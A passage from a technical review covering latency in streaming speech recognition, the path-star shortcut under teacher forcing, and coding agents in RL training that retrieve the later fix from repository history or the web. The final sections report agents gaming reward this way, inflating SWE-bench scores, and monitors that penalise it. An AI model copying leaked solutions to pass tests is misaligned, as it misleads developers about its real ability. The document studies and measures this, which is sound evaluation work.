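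The restriction greatly reduces the memory used in training, because the loss requires the joint network's output only at lattice nodes inside the windows, whereas the ordinary loss requires it at every node. This allowed batches four times as large, and training throughput rose fourfold for an LSTM model with 37 million parameters.

But the reference times have to come from somewhere else. Mahadeokar and colleagues used a separately trained recogniser of an older type, which matched the known transcript to the audio and gave each word a start and end time. They then divided each word's time evenly among its pieces. Kang and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how precise the reference times are, and that needing a second recogniser defeats the purpose of training a single model from audio to text.

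In a product, writing words late can cause extra errors. Mahadeokar and colleagues combined their recognisers with an endpointer, a network that decides from the sound alone when the speaker has finished and closes the microphone. On a set of voice commands, the ordinary transducer wrote words 600 ms late on average. The endpointer often cut it off before it had written the last ones, and the error rate rose from 7.5% to 18.5%. Fine-tuning with the restricted loss reduced the delay to 190 ms, and the same endpointer then raised the error rate only from 7.8% to 8.3%. The slower model was more accurate only when it could process the complete recording.

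### FastEmit and constrained alignment

FastEmit needs no reference times. It multiplies the gradient for writing a token by 1 + λ at every node and leaves the gradient for blanks unchanged, so training pushes the model towards writing tokens rather than blanks. Yu and colleagues used short voice-search queries to compare it with constrained alignment, an earlier method that, like the restricted loss, ties each word to a reference time.

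| Training | Error rate | Median delay of the last word (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transducer loss | 6.0% | 190 |
| Constrained alignment | 6.7% | −50 |
| FastEmit | 6.2% | −10 |

FastEmit removed nearly as much delay while adding less than a third as many errors. On LibriSpeech, it lowered the best model's error rate on test-clean from 4.4% to 3.1% and cut the median delay from 50 ms to −120 ms. Yu and colleagues explain that their models had been dropping words from long utterances and that writing words earlier reduced this, so the gain may reflect a weakness of those models. Kang and colleagues, whose Conformer already had an error rate of 3.4% without a delay penalty, found that FastEmit had about the same trade-off between delay and accuracy as their own penalty.

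Tripathi and colleagues applied constrained alignment to a model that can run with a short or a long look-ahead. With 240 ms of look-ahead, the delay fell from 767 to 119 ms and the error rate rose from 5.3% to 6.5%. With 2.4 seconds, the delay fell from 742 to 74 ms and the error rate went from 5.0% to 4.9%. Reducing the delay made the model less accurate only with the short look-ahead, because there the delay had been providing audio that the model couldn't get otherwise.

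Reference times can also improve accuracy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Pre-Training with Alignments for RNN Transducer Based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, first trained the encoder to predict the token being spoken at each frame, then continued training with the ordinary loss. On 3,400 hours of requests to Microsoft's Cortana assistant, the error rate fell from 15.11% to 10.83%, and the average delay fell from about ten 30 ms frames to six. Some of a transducer's delay may therefore come from poor training, and removing that part need not reduce accuracy.

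### The gap in 2026

Those results date from 2020 to 2022. *Reducing the Offline-Streaming Gap for Unified ASR Transducer with Consistency Regularization* (Andrusenko, Bataev and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives the best recent measurement of how much accuracy streaming loses. It compares transducers of the same size trained on the same 120,000 hours of English. One was trained with whole recordings, one with limited future audio, and the paper's own "unified" model in both ways at once, with an extra loss term that rewards agreement between its two sets of predictions. The paper also includes a larger unified model trained on more data. The table gives average word error rates (%) across a public leaderboard's test sets. The column headings give the longest the model has to wait for the audio it uses.

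| Model | Whole recording | 2.08 s | 1.12 s | 0.56 s | 0.32 s | 0.16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole recordings | 6.47 | 6.92 | 8.21 | 13.56 | 49.46 | 94.05 |
| Trained for streaming | 7.75 | 8.39 | 8.02 | 8.36 | 9.44 | 9.84 |
| Unified | 6.63 | 6.86 | 7.09 | 7.47 | 8.24 | 10.51 |
| Unified, larger | 5.91 | 6.14 | 6.29 | 6.52 | 6.92 | 8.44 |

Later audio was a leak for the model in the first row, which learned to rely on sound that isn't available in time during live use. With 0.16 seconds, it got almost every word wrong.

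The larger unified model made 10% more errors when streaming with a 0.56-second wait than when reading the whole recording, and 43% more with a 0.16-second wait. The smaller model made 13% and 59% more errors, respectively. These waits count only the audio that the encoder requires. Andrusenko and colleagues didn't measure emission delay, so the words may have appeared later than the waits suggest.

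Other current systems show gaps of similar size. For a setting that displays text within 300 ms, the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives error rates about 15% higher in Chinese and 14% higher in English, on the developers' own test sets. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes its streaming model as matching offline quality at a delay of 480 ms, based on a comparison with Whisper, an older and widely used offline model. On short English recordings, the streaming model had an error rate of 8.47% at that delay, compared with 8.39% for Whisper and 7.27% for Mistral's own offline model. At a delay of 2.4 seconds, the streaming model's error rate fell to 7.72% on short English recordings. On long ones it was 6.93%, slightly better than the 7.11% of Mistral's offline model.

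The most accurate systems still wait for the whole recording. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (Kim, 2026) reports that the best streaming entry on the Open ASR Leaderboard ranked 38th of 64 on 10 November 2026. Rankings exaggerate how much accuracy streaming loses, since the models also differ in size and training data. Kim tested a single model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and measured error rates of 1.78% offline and 1.94% in its official streaming mode on one test set, and 4.75% offline and 5.14% streaming on another.

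Kim, whose company sells speech recognition, avoids most of this loss when only the final text matters. The server drafts a transcript while the person is speaking. When they stop, it checks the draft against the complete audio in one pass and redoes it only from the first mistake onward. The final texts arrived a median of 24–25 ms after the speaker stopped, and about 98% were identical to the offline ones. This suits a voice assistant that answers at the end of a turn, but it doesn't help live captions, because viewers have already read the draft by then.

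### Delayed emission under newer objectives

Developers still have to counter delayed emission. *Chunkwise Aligners for Streaming Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the delay as common in streaming models, and reports its best streaming accuracy with the reference times moved 320 ms later. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a transducer for three Kenyan languages that counters the delay by including FastEmit in its loss, with a weight of 0.005.

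Changing the loss doesn't remove the extra delay. Voxtral Realtime doesn't use a transducer loss, and it is trained to output each word a fixed time after the word ends. Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, measured the delay until words were fully written. The median was 770 ms at a nominal delay of 80 ms, and 1,170 ms at a nominal delay of 480 ms. Part of the excess comes from the model waiting past the scheduled time, and part from writing each word piece by piece.

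In *Low-Latency LLM-Based Streaming Multi-Talker ASR with Verifiable Rewards*, Pan, Li and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a wearable device's speech recogniser, which labels each turn in a conversation with its speaker. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct words and labels cut the error rate from 20.51% to 13.14%, but the median delay before a turn's label appeared stayed at about 0.9 seconds. Adding a reward for prompt labels cut the delay to 0.32 seconds and the error rate to 12.70%. However, the share of labels that appeared before the turn had begun, which the reward did not penalise, rose from 2.1% to 5.5%.

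Rewarding promptness gives a model a new way to game the objective. Delay is measurable only for words that the recogniser got right, so a model that writes just the easy words looks fast. Zheng's reward subtracts a delay penalty from the accuracy score, with a rule meant to deny credit for speed to transcripts that match too few reference words. As printed, the formula instead cancels the penalty for those transcripts, which gives them the same delay score as the fastest one. The flaw probably did little harm, because the penalty was never worth more than one percentage point of word error rate. After training, the model set to 480 ms had a median delay of 1.04 seconds instead of 1.17, and 7.84% errors instead of 8.31%.

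The trade-off also depends on how the reward assigns credit. In *X2Streaming-ASR*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) scored accuracy and delay separately for each character of Chinese speech, so that useful and useless waits earned different rewards. Their model had an error rate of 1.53% and a mean delay of 32 ms. With one reward for the whole sentence, the error rate fell to 1.09% but the delay rose to 346 ms.

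They also forced the first model to write each character a fixed time after that character ended in the audio. Its error rate was 7.46% with no wait, 3.48% with an 80 ms wait and 1.58% with a 640 ms wait. When the model could choose the timing itself, it did as well as with the longest fixed wait at a small fraction of the mean delay, because most characters needed no extra audio.

Jia, Tamm and Van hamme (2026), in *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR*, reached a similar result for English with a small classifier that decides which words should wait for another 768 ms chunk of audio. About a third of the words waited. The error rate was 6.5% with a median delay of 306 ms, compared with 6.7% and 860 ms when every word waited for one chunk. Uncertain words could wait for more than one chunk, however, and one word in ten was delayed by at least 2.8 seconds. Limiting the wait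 to one chunk cut that delay to under a second but raised the error rate to 6.8%. With the whole recording, the same model had an error rate of 4.5%. Part of the remaining gap comes from words that stay ambiguous to the streaming encoder however long it waits.

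## Controlled experiment: shortcuts that survive a past-only rule

A streaming recogniser that waits for more audio still does its task, only later, but a model can also obey a past-only rule exactly and never learn its task. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each word of the answer from the correct earlier words, which a past-only rule allows. In use, those earlier words are correct only if the model has worked them out itself. If the hard part of a problem comes first, training gives the model its solution at every later step.

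Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small task in 2024 to show this effect. Later researchers have mostly reproduced the failure, but they disagree about its cause.

### A graph with one decision

In the path-star task, several paths of equal length lead away from one start node. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of edges, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one path. It must write out the path from start to goal. The nodes are labeled with random numbers, so only the edges show which nodes are on the same path.

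Suppose a graph has these two paths of four nodes, counting the start node:

4 → 8 → 2 → 7

4 → 5 → 1 → 3

The prompt might list the edges as 2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 8→2, 4→8, 5→1, and then give 4 as the start and 7 as the goal. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The only decision is whether to go to 8 or 5, and it is easy to make by working backwards. The one edge into 7 comes from 2, the one edge into 2 comes from 8, and 8 is next to the start. With teacher forcing, however, a model can predict most of the answer without doing this:

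| Node to predict | Correct nodes already in the input | Easiest method | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | copy the start node from the prompt | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | guess between 8 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | look up the edge that leaves 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | look up the edge that leaves 2 | 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was stopping in response to its coach's involuntary cues. A model that uses only this method has an average loss of 0.25 bits per node and gets 87.5% of the nodes right under teacher forcing. When it generates the path itself, half the time it goes to 5 and follows the edges to 3. With two paths of 20 nodes, the average loss would be 0.05 bits, and half the answers would still be wrong.

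Most of the tests for leaks would miss this. Changing later nodes doesn't affect earlier predictions, and the loss doesn't fall below its floor, which is zero because the prompt determines the answer. For the same reason, the correct earlier nodes add no information about the later ones, so the leak is zero bits by the entropy measure, but they do reduce the computation the model has to do. Scoring each position separately exposes the problem, because the first error is always at the decision.

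### Why the decision is hard to learn

Once the model can look up edges, the loss on the later nodes is almost zero, so they stop contributing to training. Only the loss on the decision can still train the model to trace the path backwards, and a partly correct trace doesn't lower it. A model that correctly steps from 7 back to 2 but then makes a mistake predicts 8 no better than before.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can make learning intractable. If a solution chains *l* operations and each could be any of |C| candidates, training may have to search |C|ˡ combinations. With ten candidates and four operations, only one combination in 10,000 would reduce the loss. They acknowledge that the search is far shorter if the model tends to repeat the same operation at each step, which is all this task requires.

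Without the correct prefix, predicting the later nodes could teach the model the intermediate steps. Predicting 2 from the prompt alone takes one step back from the goal, and predicting 8 takes one more.

### Results with and without teacher forcing

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of a single size and tested them on new graphs of the same size. They trained GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent network, from scratch. GPT-2 Large had already been trained on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which each model wrote the whole path correctly.

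| Training | Model | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 2 paths of 20 | 5 paths of 5 | 10 paths of 5 | 20 paths of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (random choice of path) | – | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher forcing | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Teacher forcing | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Teacher forcing | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Teacher forcing, path reversed | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
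| Teacher forcing, path reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Teacher forcing, path reversed | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary teacher forcing, the models did no better on new graphs than choosing a path at random, even when they fitted the training graphs perfectly. To check that the models had learned the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. On graphs with up to ten paths, the models followed that path to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. GPT-Mini rarely went wrong after receiving the correct first step, even on paths of 40 nodes, so accumulated mistakes do not explain the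 failure on new graphs.

Most shortcuts cause failures on unfamiliar data, as the pneumonia classifier's did on X-rays from new hospitals. Edge lookup is valid in every path-star graph, but it doesn't cover the decision, and the model never learned a general way to make that decision. The model therefore fails even on new graphs of exactly the same kind, though the failure is visible only when one scores whole answers or individual positions.

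Reversing the answer removes the decision, because a model that writes 7, 2, 8, 4 can look up each node from the previous one, both in training and in use. But the developer has to know the easy order in advance.

The teacherless method replaces every answer node in the input with the same dummy token and leaves the targets unchanged, so the model must predict the whole path from the prompt. Giovanni Monea and colleagues had proposed the same format in 2023 to speed up text generation. With teacherless training, GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph sizes tested, including two paths of ten nodes (98.8%, not in the table). In most of the failures, the models couldn't fit even the training graphs. On graphs with five paths, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it was working backwards. On three-digit addition, GPT-Mini learned faster with teacherless training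 than with ordinary training, but slightly slower than when it wrote the last digit first.

### Is the cheat the cause?

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the node after the start, which left nothing to look up. It still did no better than chance. They conclude that the cheat is harmful because once a model can predict the rest of the path by lookup, those nodes no longer help it learn to choose the first one, and that choice is too hard to learn by itself.

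Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced both results and looked for other causes. One was overfitting, because almost every training graph appeared with only one goal and a model could associate the answer with accidental features of the graph. Adding copies of each graph with a different goal helped several kinds of model. With this change, a larger transformer that reads in both directions learned the task in 91–100% of trials. An autoregressive model with a separate encoder for the graph succeeded in at most 45% of trials, and only on some graph sizes. Decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, still failed whenever the edges were in random order.

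In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then found several ways to make decoder-only transformers learn the task with teacher forcing. These included hiding or replacing some of the correct nodes in the input, training on branching trees and testing on simple paths, and varying the length of the paths during training.

The most informative change was to use a random node on the path as the goal during training. In the small graph above, if the goal is 8, the model only has to copy it. If the goal is 2, the model has to trace back one step, and if it is 7, the model has to trace back two. Edge lookup still works for all the later nodes, yet the models learned to make the decision. Blocking the cheat is therefore unnecessary if training includes easier versions of the hard step. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes do this in some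 way.

In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the models had to list the first and last node of every path before answering, which requires tracing the paths but not choosing between them. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task, which suggests that choosing a path isn't the main difficulty.

These were small models with eight layers, trained on graphs with two to five paths of 5 to 15 nodes. Each method became less reliable as the graphs grew. The models still had not learned the unmodified task after 100 million examples, even with two paths of five nodes.

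*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the failure to next-token training and says it persists even with sufficient data. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that the failure depends on which tokens the loss covers. They trained autoregressive transformers on up to 50 million different graphs, with a loss on the edge list as well as the answer, and accuracy exceeded 95% for most graph sizes. With a loss on the answer alone, the same number of examples was not enough. They suggest that predicting the edges forces a model to represent the graph's structure, but they don't establish how this works.

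A model can therefore learn the task with next-token training, which rules out the strongest version of the original claim. The training is still very inefficient for a problem that a person can solve at a glance.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction keeps the correct prefix but adds outputs that predict tokens further ahead. At node 4 in the small graph, the usual output must predict 8 and a second output must predict 2. The model can't find 2 with a single lookup from 4, but it can by stepping back once from 7. Training the second output therefore teaches the model part of the method that the usual output needs. After training, the model can drop the extra outputs and generate one token at a time.

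In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that one extra output was enough for a transformer to solve graphs with two paths of five nodes. A model with 16 million parameters reached 100% accuracy after training on 500,000 graphs, while next-token training stayed at 50%. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer and for two paths of three nodes, the extra output leads the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to trace the path back from it.

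A follow-up experiment used graphs in which every node on the path branches, so that edge lookup can't predict the next node. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training was still better in most settings, so part of its advantage must come from something other than avoiding the cheat. Multi-token training also helped with two other puzzles. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven outputs. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

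Multi-token prediction is less dependable on larger graphs. It failed on a graph with five paths of five nodes, even with four outputs, in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025). Only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens was perfect on that graph. Frydenlund had likewise found that ranking future tokens by how soon they appear worked better than treating them as an unordered set. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three objectives with extra token predictions significantly degraded next-token prediction, and proposes predicting the model's own next internal state instead.

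Other remedies add information about the future to the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later stretch of the path as a subgoal and otherwise keeps standard teacher forcing. *Semformer* (2024) adds planning tokens after the prompt and trains them to encode the coming answer. When the model is used, it has to generate the subgoal or compute the plan itself. The added information would be a leak if the program supplied it then too.

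### Diffusion models and the backward route

A masked diffusion model can fill in the answer in any order, so it can start at the goal. Trainin and colleagues found that their diffusion models did this without any instruction to work backwards. The diffusion models needed far fewer training graphs than autoregressive models of the same size, about 21 million parameters. On two paths of 20 nodes, a diffusion model got 99.96% of the nodes right. An autoregressive model had not converged on two paths of ten nodes after the full 50 million examples.

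The difference comes from the order in which the models write the path. When both kinds of model had to write it in reverse, they needed similar numbers of examples. The same was true when they had to predict only the node after the start, a task without the diffusion model's easy steps. Trainin and colleagues therefore describe the backward route as a shortcut too, and doubt that diffusion models are better at looking ahead. This shortcut is harmless because it starts from the goal, which is in the prompt during both training and use.

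The advantage shrinks when the model has less freedom over the order. Filling in two nodes at a time barely affected accuracy on the 20-node paths, but accuracy fell to 76% of nodes with four at a time and 36% with eight. To generate long outputs, a diffusion model usually has to finish one block of text before starting the next. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that this restriction brought back random guessing at the first token of a block, and that reducing the block size to one token restored perfect performance.

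*The Factorization Curse* (2024) had already reported reliable success with a related masked objective. As with the diffusion models, the gain comes from hiding parts of the answer that ordinary teacher forcing would reveal.

### Evidence from ordinary language

Nobody has shown the Clever Hans cheat in a model trained on ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it affects fiction. A novel may present a betrayal, then the backstory that explains it, then a resolution the author planned from the beginning. A model could learn to predict the resolution from the earlier chapters without learning to set up a betrayal that can be resolved. They did not test this and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much weaker in complex tasks, because small changes to the path-star task made it learnable.

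Next-token models seem to compute further ahead on some tasks than on others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal state held about later tokens before the model began writing. This information decreased steadily with distance on text from an artificial grammar, but on long path-finding problems it stayed comparatively high with both next-token and multi-token training.

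Fahes and colleagues tested soft teacher forcing, which blends the model's predictions into the correct prefix. They report gains of 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points on the GSM8K school math problems for seven models with up to nine billion parameters. Adding random noise to the prefix instead gained less than one point. This is indirect evidence that the correct prefix makes training less effective on real text, but it doesn't show that the models had been using a shortcut. The method also increased training time by 42%.

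Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also avoid the problem, since they can trace the path backwards in the reasoning and then copy it in the right order. They still have to learn to do this from worked examples or rewards.

### A decoder that ignores its audio

A related shortcut has appeared in speech processing, where a model can rely on the correct prefix instead of the recording. Banerjee and Arora (2026), in *PairAlign*, trained a system to turn three-second clips of speech into short strings of symbols that make recordings convenient to search and compare. An encoder processes the audio, and an autoregressive decoder writes the string. The training program uses two versions of each clip with the same content. It derives a target string from the first version and trains the decoder to predict that string from either version.

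With teacher forcing, the decoder can often predict the next symbol from the correct symbols before it and make little use of the audio. When it has to generate a string without those correct symbols, it may produce nearly the same string for every clip. The system can also make its own task easier, which isn't possible in the path-star task, because a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the targets in the last stage of training, and those targets can become generic too.

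As countermeasures, Banerjee and Arora corrupted some of the earlier symbols in the decoder's input, randomly blocked part of its attention to earlier symbols, and gave it a constant summary of the whole clip. They also added a loss term that required the correct string to be more probable than the strings of other clips in the batch.

The most obvious measure of success is whether two versions of a clip produce the same string, but a decoder that writes one string for everything also scores perfectly. When Banerjee and Arora removed either the parts that weaken the decoder's reliance on earlier symbols or the comparison with other clips, agreement could reach 100% for this reason. Removing the summary made the strings longer and less stable. With all these parts in place, the system used 8.28 symbols per second on a standard speech collection, compared with 28.21 for the simpler tokeniser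 it started from, and different clips still produced different strings. The shorter strings lose some fine acoustic detail, so denser tokenisers can still be better at finding the closest match.

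## Observation of training runs: coding agents that look up the later fix

Developers train coding agents on bugs that somebody has already fixed. The agent starts from a copy of the project as it was before the fix, but the copy has often included the project's later history, which contains the fix. In one training run, the share of attempts in which the agent looked at later history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

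### How a repair task is built

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores saved versions called commits. Someone who fixes a bug usually submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests that fail on the old code.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes how it turns such changes into training tasks. A program separates the repair from its tests and restores the repository to the base commit, its state before the repair. It then packs everything into a container, an isolated copy of the files and software the project needs. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass after the repair.

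The agent receives the container and a description of the bug, and can read files, run programs and edit the code. After each complete attempt, called a rollout, a grader runs tests that the agent was not given. Epoch AI distinguishes two kinds of tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 such tasks. Some failed because of the bug and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. In training, the reward is typically 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

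### How the fix stays in the container

The usual way to build a container is to copy the whole repository and reset it to the base commit. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a reset returns the files to an earlier state but leaves the later commits in storage. In the training containers used in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the base commit. One of those commits is the fix, which an agent can read without an internet connection.

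The later fix is future information because no fix will exist yet when the agent works on a new bug. The agent doesn't see the hidden tests, but a repair known to pass them is just as useful.

Agents can legitimately read history from before the base commit, because they would also have it in real use. Programmers often read it to find out when a fault first appeared, and Gui counts routine browsing of the history as honest work. But when the history also includes later commits, the same habit can lead an agent to the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent working on bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code from web pages. The task description hinted that an earlier version had worked correctly. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history for the bug's issue number, which would have been good practice on a live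 bug, and read the commit it found.

The problem was common in public training sets. For *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments and audited the rollouts every one to three days. Two sets of repair tasks, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, came with the complete project history. In a set of coding tasks from Xiaomi, 519 of 2,698 containers still held the finished code on another branch.

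### Training with the leak open

Liu and colleagues at the software company Snowflake and three American universities trained a nine-billion-parameter model without removing the later history. At step 10, the model issued a command that reached past the base commit in about 5% of rollouts. By step 200 it did so in 99%, and the figure for the whole run was 39%. They estimate that this behaviour raised mean reward by 0.30, or about three extra successes in every ten attempts if each reward is 0 or 1.

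The growth follows from how this kind of training assigns credit. The program makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass by copying the fix, and one of the other six passes without copying it. The average reward is then 3/8.

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Two that copy the fix | 1 | +0.625 each |
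| One that repairs the bug unaided | 1 | +0.625 |
| Five that fail unaided | 0 | −0.375 each |

Copies score an average of 0.625 above the group's mean reward and unaided attempts score an average of 0.21 below it, so training makes copying more likely. The next group of eight will probably contain more copies. When all eight copy and pass, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing more from the task. Similarly, edge lookup in the path-star graphs removed the loss on the later nodes.

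Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that some rollout has already tried, so the coding agents could not learn to look up the later fix until a rollout had done it. It was enough that one rollout in twenty did. With cross entropy, gradient descent could teach the translation model to copy even though it had never copied before.

Xiaomi saw the same trend when it trained a different model, Qwen3-32B, in containers that still held later commits. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that the count of keywords associated with searching the history grew during training. Xiaomi traced the leak to the official SWE-bench containers, where the fixes had not been properly deleted. It then switched to corrected containers for evaluation and cleaned its own training containers in the same way.

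Leftover files can leak the solution, as leftover history can. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks that required a whole new feature. Some containers still held copies of the reference code in build folders and caches. In one early run, the model recovered such code in 12.33% of its rollouts on these tasks, and those rollouts made up 42.84% of the rewarded ones. Rollouts that recovered the code were therefore about five times as likely to be rewarded as those that didn't.

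### Inferring cause from an uncontrolled run

These figures describe what models did while a leak was open, not how well the same models would have learned to repair bugs without it. Measuring that would require a second training run that differed only in the leak, followed by a test of both models in clean containers.

The measures are also imprecise. A command that reaches past the base commit may not find the fix, so the 99% is an upper limit on copying from the history at that stage. Xiaomi's keyword count includes legitimate searches and misses any that used other words. The 0.30 might partly reflect timing. If the comparison pooled rollouts from the whole run, the ones that looked ahead came mostly from later steps, when the model may have been better overall.

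Task difficulty can distort the picture too. The Qwen team had already removed later commits from its containers, and had closed the network for tasks that didn't need it, before it reviewed how its model Qwen-Turbo behaved on the training tasks:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix outside the container | 7.0% | 61.7% |
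| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The second row suggests that searching the history stopped helping once the later commits were gone. That is probably right, but the comparison can't prove it, because Gui found that such attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Harder tasks would lower the searchers' success rate even if their searches helped. For the same reason, the 72.3% figure may understate how much a finished solution helps.

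Running the same tasks with and without the later history avoids this difficulty. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes such a test for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The working files are identical in both versions, and only the later history differs. This is the prefix-invariance test applied to a coding agent. Because an agent's results vary between attempts, the test has to compare average scores instead of checking for identical outputs.

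### Inflated evaluation scores

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages. None of the models scored higher after the clean-up. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 dropped 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 dropped 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash dropped 2.0. Since only the history changed, these drops are the best estimate of how much that leak alone raised scores in an evaluation.

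Liu and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model through 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with the repository history and the network both open, and another 60 with both closed. It solved 39 (65%) in the first setting and 30 (50%) in the second. In 19 of the 39 successes, the model had exploited the open container. It found the fix in the history in 17 of these and fetched code over the network in 7, with some overlap. If the trials were independent, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so its size is uncertain. The audit of individual rollouts is firmer evidence that the model used the leak. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the leak much less often in the same setting.

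The largest audit comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had another model read 731 rollouts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which ones had passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the bundled history in 9%. Of the successful rollouts, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain then replaced each history with a single fresh commit and blocked the network except for the installation of software packages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

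| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, closed | SWE-bench Multilingual, open | SWE-bench Multilingual, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | – | – | 76.3 | 76.1 |

For Opus 4.6, the drop on SWE-bench Pro was also less than a point. The leak therefore distorted comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the open setting but lower in the closed one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of its apparent improvement came from access to existing fixes.

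Jain treats the drops as a proxy, because closing the network may also prevent some honest successes. The size of the drops also depends on the instructions, since attempts to retrieve the fix became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Not all newer models showed large drops. On SWE-bench Multilingual, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points, depending on the version and its reasoning setting.

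The share of copied successes is much larger than the score inflation because the models often looked up fixes they could have worked out themselves. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have fallen to about 32% with both routes closed, but it scored 73.0%. The smaller audit by Liu and colleagues shows the same pattern, with 20 exploit-free successes in the open setting and 30 in the closed one.

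### Altered training

An inflated score is easy to correct by closing the leak and testing the model again. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to retrieve fixes during training needs retraining. The share of successes that were copied also matters more in training than the inflation does, because every copied success reinforces copying, including on tasks the model could have used for practice.

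The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the Qwen team. It trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that read the complete record of each rollout and lowered the reward when it recognised a shortcut, such as opening the original pull request. The team updated the list of shortcuts as training went on. A pass counts as clean if it didn't trigger the monitor:

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
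|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor scored higher on all three benchmarks when judged by the tests alone, but far lower when only clean passes counted. Its clean score also fell sharply late in training, while the share of rollouts that passed the tests could stay high, so someone who watched only the reward would have kept training.

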